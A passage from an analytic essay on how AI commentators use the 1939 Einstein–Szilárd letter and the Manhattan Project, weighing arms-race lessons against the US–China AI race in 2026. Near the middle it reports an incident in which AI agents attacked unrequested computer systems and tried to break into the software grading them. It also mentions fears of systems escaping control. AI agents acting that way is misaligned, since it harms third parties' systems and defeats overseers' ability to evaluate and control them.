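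Someone who accepts Burja and Lerangis's conclusion might decide to run an AI company instead of advising one. Palladium asks whether Szilárd would have kept control of the bomb if he had set up his own Manhattan Project, or "simply lost a bigger fight". Bush's experience suggests he would have lost. Bush ran the research, chose the people and had influence with the president, which was enough to get the bomb built but not to stop the arms race that followed.

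## How have AI commentators used the 1939 letter?

People who write about AI refer more often to the letter, and to the project they believe it started, than to the rest of Szilárd's career. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Rebecca Gibbons, 2026) notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed. People who make that comparison disagree about its lesson. Some admire the letter because institutions acted on it, and some want to copy the Manhattan Project. Others see a race that should never have been run, or an explanation of why people build things that frighten them.

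### A warning that institutions acted on

Yashwant Singh, an Indian sociologist, treats the letter as a success in his March 2026 article *AI Has Its Einstein Moment. It’s Missing Everything That Came After*. He writes that Einstein named the danger clearly enough for institutions to form around it. Within years the Manhattan Project existed, and within a decade governments were negotiating over arms control. He thinks AI has had its own Einstein moment several times, in warnings from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and from the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction, but that no comparable institutions have followed.

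Singh thinks the 1939 warning worked because of four conditions:

- Fission was a single technology with a specific danger.
- One government could receive the warning and act on it.
- There was a recognisable enemy.
- The scientists who understood the subject were few enough to mobilise.

Singh finds none of these in AI, which hundreds of organisations are developing at once. Whoever slows down loses out immediately, while everyone shares the risk of going faster, so the result can be harmful even when each company acts sensibly. The companies building AI also have the most say over its rules. He wants compulsory disclosure, independent monitoring, and agreements between rivals who do not trust each other, modelled on arms control.

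But the institution Singh admires built the bomb. The letter itself led to a committee with $6,000 to spend, and the Manhattan Project that followed created much of the danger that arms control later had to limit. Governments discussed international control in 1946, but those talks failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972, 33 years after the letter. Singh partly recognises this when he says that the Manhattan Project needed speed while AI needs restraint, but that difference makes the letter a poor example of the sequence he wants AI to complete. He also counts a recognisable enemy among the conditions that AI lacks, though many American officials already see China as one, and an enemy is the condition most likely to turn a warning into a weapons programme.

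Singh doesn't expect AI to cause a disaster like Hiroshima, because he thinks it will gradually harm jobs and reliable knowledge, with no single event to force governments to act. Gibbons, however, lists sudden dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. Even a sudden disaster might not help efforts to control AI, since Hiroshima gave people a reason to want arms control but also led Stalin to assign hundreds of thousands of workers to building a Soviet bomb.

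### A programme to copy

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the history of the atomic bomb to predict how the government will respond to superintelligence. People mocked Szilárd's appeals for secrecy, but scientists changed their minds as experimental results arrived, and the government launched the Manhattan Project once a majority believed that a bomb was close. Aschenbrenner expects that as AI systems improve by successive factors of ten, scientists, executives and officials will likewise come to agree that superintelligence is near, and the government will take charge.

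He is right that results persuaded people, but no majority of scientists moved Roosevelt, who acted on the findings of a small British committee.

Calls for an AI Manhattan Project predate Aschenbrenner's essays. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina complained that such calls were "thick on the ground". They cited one from Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and another from a former director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a programme, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

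Officials soon adopted the Manhattan Project comparison. According to Gibbons, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a post in which his department called AI "the next Manhattan Project". On the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win.

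Government funding so far has gone to something more modest than a Manhattan Project. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, applies AI to scientific research. Federal agencies have committed just over $5 billion to 278 projects (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). By comparison, Belfield estimated in 2022 that the Manhattan Project's peak year, at 0.4 percent of American output, was equivalent to about $84 billion.

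One practical objection to copying the Manhattan Project is that the people, money and know-how are in private companies, which are already competing for customers (Poneman 2024, *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*). *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that the government probably does not need to take over the industry. Controlling bomb material gives a country control of the bomb, but AI may be more like a general input that thousands of producers combine with their own tools and equipment. Most military technology is like this, and a government can keep a weapon secret without owning every factory that supplies its parts.

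Another objection, raised in Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, is that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the original project gathered momentum. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were copying its results. *America's Superintelligence Project* states that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If that is true, a crash programme could speed up China's AI development as well as America's, unless its security were much better than the Manhattan Project's.

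### A race against nobody

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield pairs the Manhattan Project with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, which can carry nuclear warheads.

The Soviet Union tested its first ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In November the Gaither Report, from a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of a missile gap. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1961 at the latest, or as early as 1959 if the Soviet government hurried, and thousands later in the 1960s. Several hundred missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to strike back. Soviet leaders might then have attacked, or used the threat of attack to get their way.

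Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, at the height of this alarm. In 1961 he learned of a new intelligence estimate. By his account, the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, and the United States had about forty. Khrushchev had boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg concluded that the Soviet Union could have built many more in those three years and had chosen not to, so perhaps it was not planning a war of conquest.

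Belfield thinks the scare may have brought the build-up of ICBMs forward by about five years. He also cites the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. In 1956 the Soviet Union had 30 of the M-4 bombers that had caused the alarm.

Belfield also blames the way the truth came out. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, signalled in a speech that the US government knew there was no missile gap. Belfield treats the largest nuclear explosion in history, nine days later, as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced that test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke. The speech may still have humiliated Khrushchev and so contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later, as Belfield suggests.

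Belfield wrote the essay for people who work on AI risk, and he quotes Ellsberg on life at RAND because he expects them to recognise it. The analysts worked long hours, talked about nothing but work, and believed they understood the danger better than the generals or the president. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, declined a generous pension plan because neither expected to live to collect it. Belfield had heard people in AI say the same about their own pensions. He thinks the analysts and the atomic scientists were sincere and brilliant but made the same mistake.

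He draws three lessons:

- **Make sure you are in a race.** Governments can watch for researchers who stop publishing, track where large computing clusters are and what they run, follow official spending, and spy. Missing papers were what alerted Flyorov in 1942.
- **Be careful about secrecy.** The estimate that disproved the missile gap was classified above top secret, which kept the myth alive. Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos. Ellsberg thought that access to secrets had been his undoing, because it fixed his attention on a threat that did not exist.
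- **Do not give up experts' power.** Both crash programmes needed specialists to argue for them and then to do the work. Specialists can refuse, or threaten to leave.

Christian Ruhl, a security researcher, was among the readers who raised objections on the forum where the essay appeared. He thought it relied partly on hindsight. The physicists of 1939 faced great uncertainty, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb was possible, so he thought they were right to act on their fear. Belfield agreed that the decisions of 1939–42 and 1957–59 were defensible, but his point was that neither build-up stopped once the truth was known, in 1944 and 1961. His evidence is stronger on this point because it does not require anyone in 1939 to have guessed what Speer would do in 1942.

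The two men then wrote an article together for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, with more caveats. They accept that some crash programmes are justified, and that the American scientists were "surely right" to press for theirs in 1942. They also argue that AI is especially prone to false alarms, because software is harder to inspect than missiles and a government can easily fake an advance. They cite the American and allied lead in chips, research and talent as a reason for calm about China. They were writing in 2022, and by Belfield's first lesson anyone relying on that lead now would have to check it again.

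Another reader objected that both main cases support the thesis, while a contrary one, the American belief that a Soviet bomb was a decade away, gets a single sentence. Ruhl offered the hydrogen bomb as an example of a race in which the United States had, if anything, underestimated its rival. Belfield conceded that he had not shown his cases to be typical, and that anyone looking for a general pattern would find the essay inadequate. He had wanted to give a machine-learning researcher who knew little history a story to remember, so that one day someone would ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?"

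That is a fair defence of the essay as a reminder, but nobody can use the essay to argue that fears of a rival are usually wrong. Two vivid stories of mistaken fears could also make a reader too slow to believe in a real race.

One reader questioned the third lesson because he thought the scientists had used their power very effectively, only for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that experts should not call for a race on the grounds that it looks inevitable, and that they should leave a project once their reason for joining it has gone. He noted that Oppenheimer, Fermi and others opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, lost, and went on taking part. Rotblat did leave Los Alamos, but his departure changed nothing there. One resignation is easy to hide, so a threat to resign probably has to come from a group large enough to delay the work. Langosco reports that Burja and Lerangis think only decision-makers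 can reliably affect decisions, so they would doubt that even a group's threat would work.

Ord, whose report appeared the same year, was more hopeful about AI. Because the world was not on the brink of total war and the new technologies were not weapons, he hoped their development would avoid the arms-race dynamic of the 1940s. He expected companies, and perhaps open academic projects, to develop them, whereas competing national programmes had pursued the bomb. The American government now publicly promotes a race, which makes that hope look weaker. Ord acknowledged that he might be wrong, and advised treating the history of the bomb as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

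Ord's report also suggests a better way to follow Belfield's first lesson. Ord charts the prerequisites for the bomb. Some are required, such as a major political commitment, and others are alternatives, such as a uranium-235 or plutonium bomb, or a graphite or heavy-water reactor. He grades the difficulty of each by how long it took and how many national programmes failed at it.

Germany had uranium, capable physicists and, by Ord's grading, a moderate political commitment as early as 1939, so anyone counting those would have seen a serious rival. But it had wrongly ruled out graphite, apparently never thought of using fast neutrons, and never made a major political commitment. Missing one compulsory step is enough to stop a programme, so a government that wants to know whether it is in a race has to find out what its rival lacks. That is much harder to see from outside than what the rival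 has.

### Why people build what they fear

Roberto Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, starts from a puzzle. Many people at the leading AI companies think that superintelligence might destroy civilisation, and they keep working on it. Tallarita, a law professor, went through Rhodes's history of the bomb looking for the reasons that had kept the physicists at work. They include:

- **Inevitability.** Rhodes writes that the scientific method does not filter for benevolence. If someone is bound to make the discovery, there seems little point in asking whether one should.
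- **The enemy.** Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to make the bomb in case Germany did, despite their doubts about using it.
- **National standing.** The Australian diplomat Richard Butler found that governments without nuclear weapons could not accept that others needed them for security while they did not.
- **Disbelief.** In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in matter could destroy the earth, and then judged this unlikely. Tallarita admits to the same failing. He has pestered his friends about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence in 2015, but the danger has not changed how he lives.

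He concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons.

Fear of an enemy is the best supported of these explanations, because the physicists gave it as their reason at the time. It cannot explain why nearly all of them stayed on the project once Germany was no longer a competitor, and they gave Rotblat other reasons for staying. National standing may help explain why later governments wanted the bomb, but it hardly explains why a refugee in Birmingham would.

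Tallarita's question also assumes that the physicists knew they were building something that could wipe out humanity. Most of them expected the bomb to destroy cities, and Bethe soon ruled out igniting the atmosphere, the only way they could see that it might kill everyone. An AI researcher who builds superintelligence while believing it may well kill everyone is therefore doing something the bomb's makers did not do, and fear of an enemy is not a good reason to do it, because the researcher's own side may well die too.

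Barak takes inevitability further, concluding in Windows on Theory that a pause in AI development would probably make no long-term difference. Training a model of size N on a comparable amount of data now takes on the order of N² operations. Each piece of data adds only a fixed amount of information, however large the model, so he thinks the computation per piece need not grow with N and someone will find a more efficient method. If the leaders paused in the meantime, several companies or countries could reach the same point at the same time, an effect known as an overhang. He thinks the atomic bomb would have spread in the same way if it had been developed later.

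This assumes that research on cheaper methods would continue through the pause, which depends on what the pause forbids. Barak's argument is about who gets the technology and when. Even if the same parties eventually got it, the delay could be worthwhile if people used the time to learn how to make AI safe.

Two other commentators draw opposite lessons about AI researchers from the physicists' history. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the scientists of the Manhattan Project worried about the bomb almost from the outset but "felt impotent", and sees AI engineers in the same position. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) argues from the same history that scientists have considerable influence, and with it a moral and political responsibility.

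The evidence for each comes from a different part of the war. In 1940 and 1941 a few physicists persuaded two governments to pursue a bomb. In 1945 a petition with seventy signatures did not reach Truman. Posner also overstates how common the worry was, since Rotblat thought that scientists with a social conscience were a minority. And some of the people raising the alarm about AI run the companies that build it. Gibbons compares Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, because each of them can decide to release a system that might eventually harm millions. If she is right, they resemble the officials who ignored the 1945 petition more than the scientists who signed it.

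### Mistakes that travel with the story

Several of these writers repeat claims about the 1940s that the documents do not support. Posner writes that the letter urged a nuclear weapons programme and precipitated the Manhattan Project. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*, an essay on how people talk about the AI race, also credits Szilárd and Einstein with initiating the project. In Scientific American, an AI researcher who wants the field to avoid repeating the nuclear story dates the end of the German bomb effort to 1944.

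| Claim | Repeated by | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| The letter called for or started the Manhattan Project | Posner; *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories*; *Are you really in a race?* | It led to the Uranium Committee; the large commitment came after the British report of 1941 |
| Hitler decided against a bomb in June 1942 | *Are you really in a race?*; Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | The army and Speer decided, and Hitler went along |
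| The German bomb effort stopped in 1944 | Scientific American | Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942; the Americans found out in late 1944 |
| Byrnes kept Szilárd's petition from Truman | *Are you really in a race?* | Groves held it until August, and Stimson's assistant filed it |

The first mistake does the most damage to Singh and Posner, who rely on the letter having been powerful. Belfield's argument doesn't depend on that, because Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant also pressed for a bomb and had more effect than Einstein. Moving the end of the German effort to 1944 hides the fact that the mistaken race lasted about two and a half years.

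The mistake about Hitler matters for Belfield's advice. A spy might have reported a single decision by a dictator, but Germany gave up on the bomb gradually, so an Allied agent would have had no order to steal.

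## Where does the comparison between 1939 and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Whether a warning about AI will have effects like those of the 1939 warnings depends on what people know about their rivals, who has the money to act, and what kind of danger they have in mind, so an accurate history of the 1940s can't settle the question. The situation in late 2026 differs from Roosevelt's on all three points. Some of the differences make a warning less likely to start a race, and others make it more likely.

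| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1939–45 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the rival | Americans learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up on a wartime bomb in 1942 | Outside firms can score a released Chinese model on the day it appears, but not an unreleased one |
| Who pays | Governments, above all the American one | Mostly companies with customers and investors |
| State of the work when the warning came | No large programme anywhere | An industry that was already growing |
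| Danger | Bombs that their owners control | Systems that may escape their owners' control, as well as misuse |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium ore and the plants to process it | Advanced chips |
| Contact with the rival | None with Germany | Talks between the American and Chinese governments |

### Seeing the rival

The Americans stayed in a mistaken race because they could not find out what German laboratories were doing. Today anyone can test a Chinese AI model once it is on sale. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot put its Kimi K3.1 Pro model online. The programmer Simon Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), written that evening, already cited a score of 55 from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Three leading American models had scored 53, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Kimi, with 58.

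Scores like these also give an idea of how far behind a rival is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and compares each with the first closed model on public sale that scored as well. By this measure, on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with downloadable weights, 177 days. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says America's lead over China is longer, but rarely more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

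American officials knew far less about Germany in 1943. But these figures have a large gap because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. They also don't measure what a government intends. The most important fact about the German programme in 1942 was a choice by the army and Speer, which nobody could have discovered by testing German equipment.

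Public scores for AI models make a race against a non-existent rival less likely, but they may worsen a race against a real one. The papers that Goudsmit read in Strasbourg gave the Americans a reason to relax, while American companies see from each strong Chinese release that a competitor is a few months behind them. Companies in the same country are also racing one another, and the Manhattan Project had no equivalent to this.

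### Money that did not wait for a warning

In 1939 Szilárd could not get a graphite company to lend him $2,000 worth of material. AI companies can raise huge sums from investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November 2026, close to the $84 billion that Belfield gave in 2022 as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year.

The warnings also came at different stages of development. When Einstein signed his letter, the largest uranium programme in the world was a handful of university experiments, whereas the researchers who asked for a pause in 2023 were reacting to products that people were already using. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned that AI might soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asked the American government to support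 an international effort to develop ways of slowing this research, because each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

The AI industry already exists, so a warning cannot start it, and in this respect the comparison with 1939 fits AI companies poorly. It fits the American government better. The government's Genesis Mission had committed only about $5 billion, and a warning that China was about to win could still persuade officials to launch a crash programme on top of the companies' work.

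Private money also makes a race harder to end. An AI company still has customers and shareholders to satisfy even if its most feared rival drops out. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom" on safety.

### A danger that the owner may not control

Accidents aside, an atomic bomb explodes when its owner decides to use it, but many people who warn about AI fear systems that will not do what their owners want. Amodei's essay describes an incident of this kind at OpenAI in July 2026. A large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the software that was grading them. Amodei calls the damage minimal, but worries that within six to twelve months a similar group could be able to take over the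 whole internet.

The fear of losing control of an AI system resembles the wartime fear of igniting the atmosphere more than the fear of a German bomb, since an uncontrollable system would endanger the country that built it. Bethe dispelled the fear about the atmosphere with a calculation. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, so the danger remains a reason for restraint.

How much the danger of AI restrains people depends on whether they think it applies to their own project. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that "with the right choices" the risks can be made very small. Amodei also thinks that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first. In the illustration with invented numbers, his views correspond to a low *r* for a careful builder and a very large loss if a rival succeeds, which together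 favour building.

Officials are also giving a warning much closer to Einstein's. After a summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer systems, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). People who hear both warnings have to decide which danger is greater, and the Chinese models are easier to point to because nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system.

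### Uranium and chips

Groves slowed the Soviet bomb by controlling nearly all of the world's known uranium. The American government is trying to do something similar with chips. In November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier Nvidia product. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules again, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

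The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country without uranium could not make a bomb, but Chinese companies with fewer good chips have still produced a model about three months behind the best American ones on sale. Copying may partly explain this. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Chinese companies can distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers, and that they can also steal American algorithms and models.

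Stealing an AI model would help a rival more than stealing atomic secrets did in the 1940s. Soviet spies saved their country only a year or two, because it still had to find uranium and build factories. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have worse American models to learn from and less worth stealing. The United States could not have slowed the German programme this way, because German physicists had no access to the Manhattan Project's results. The Soviet case is closer, since Soviet physicists did copy American work and Stalin put his full effort behind a bomb only after the Americans had used one. An American slowdown would probably slow Chinese companies, but nobody knows by how much, and the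 effect would shrink if Chinese companies became better at doing their own research.

Chip controls may also push China to rely on itself. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry. He thought that industry was many years behind, though he was defending the controls at the time.

### A delay of six weeks

The Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it disappeared. By contrast, on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had caused the delay, and he promised to extend it if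 this work progressed too slowly.

When a new model advances the frontier, Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using it in research on better models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

These steps are modest, but nobody in charge of the Manhattan Project did anything comparable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors will sometimes tolerate caution, though the price may have risen for other reasons.

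The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because the company's research continues while the training run waits.

The group expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous model,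 which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

Both sets of estimates come from one model, so they support each other less than they seem to, and the AI Futures Project stresses that its figures are very uncertain. But even the longest estimated delay is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The managers of the Manhattan Project never named a condition for stopping. Amodei's condition is harder to check than whether Germany had a bomb, because it depends on the judgement of people who have a great deal to lose by stopping. Rotblat had no outside evaluators to turn to when he left Los Alamos, but Amodei has promised to give such evaluators roughly the access that employees have. That would at least let someone without shares in the company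 look at the evidence.

### Talking to the rival

Roosevelt could not have negotiated with Hitler over uranium, and when Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb, Churchill refused. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, spent much of the autumn of 2026 talking about AI. In September Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week they agreed on a channel for handling such incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

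President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety limits, and Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the talks Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

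So far these talks have produced no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. The military understanding concerns what armed forces do with AI, and would not have prevented the incident at OpenAI, which happened during a company's own tests. The Americans also kept chip controls out of the September safety talks and tightened the controls three days before the summit.

Distrust is another obstacle, because governments tend to ask what a rival gains from a warning, even when the warning is true. Singh expects each bloc to be suspicious of any safety standard that the other supports. A research centre at Fudan University, in Shanghai, has already described Anthropic's proposal for a pause shared between countries as part of a wider strategy that includes defence work and lobbying. Beria was similarly suspicious of the MAUD report.

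Still, the talks are one difference from 1939, and they matter more if one country can achieve little by slowing down alone. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down.

### Did warnings about AI bring in the money?

Einstein's letter did not launch the Manhattan Project, and even if it had, that would not show that warnings about AI caused the boom in AI investment. Historians worked out the letter's influence by finding out who approved money, when, and what they had read. Working out whether warnings increased investment in AI requires the same kind of evidence.

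Concern about the danger of AI itself helped to create Anthropic, one of the companies now at the front of the race. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it did not take the dangers of AI seriously enough. Lawfare also quotes Anthropic's reason for building a technology it considers dangerous, which is that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would like developers who care about safety to be among the leaders.

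That does not show that the concern increased the total amount of AI development. Amodei had already helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and he and his colleagues might well have kept building larger models there. Their departure did add a competitor. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. Amodei replies that Anthropic aims to show that responsible practices are possible, so that other companies copy them. He says that when new employees told the firms they had turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those firms became more interested in it.

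Both effects are plausible, and neither man has compared their sizes. Anthropic's $81 billion share sale doesn't help much, because by 2026 investors were buying part of a business with many paying customers. The company's first few years, when it had little revenue, would be more informative. Records of why its early investors put in money, and where they would otherwise have put it, could show how much the warnings influenced them.
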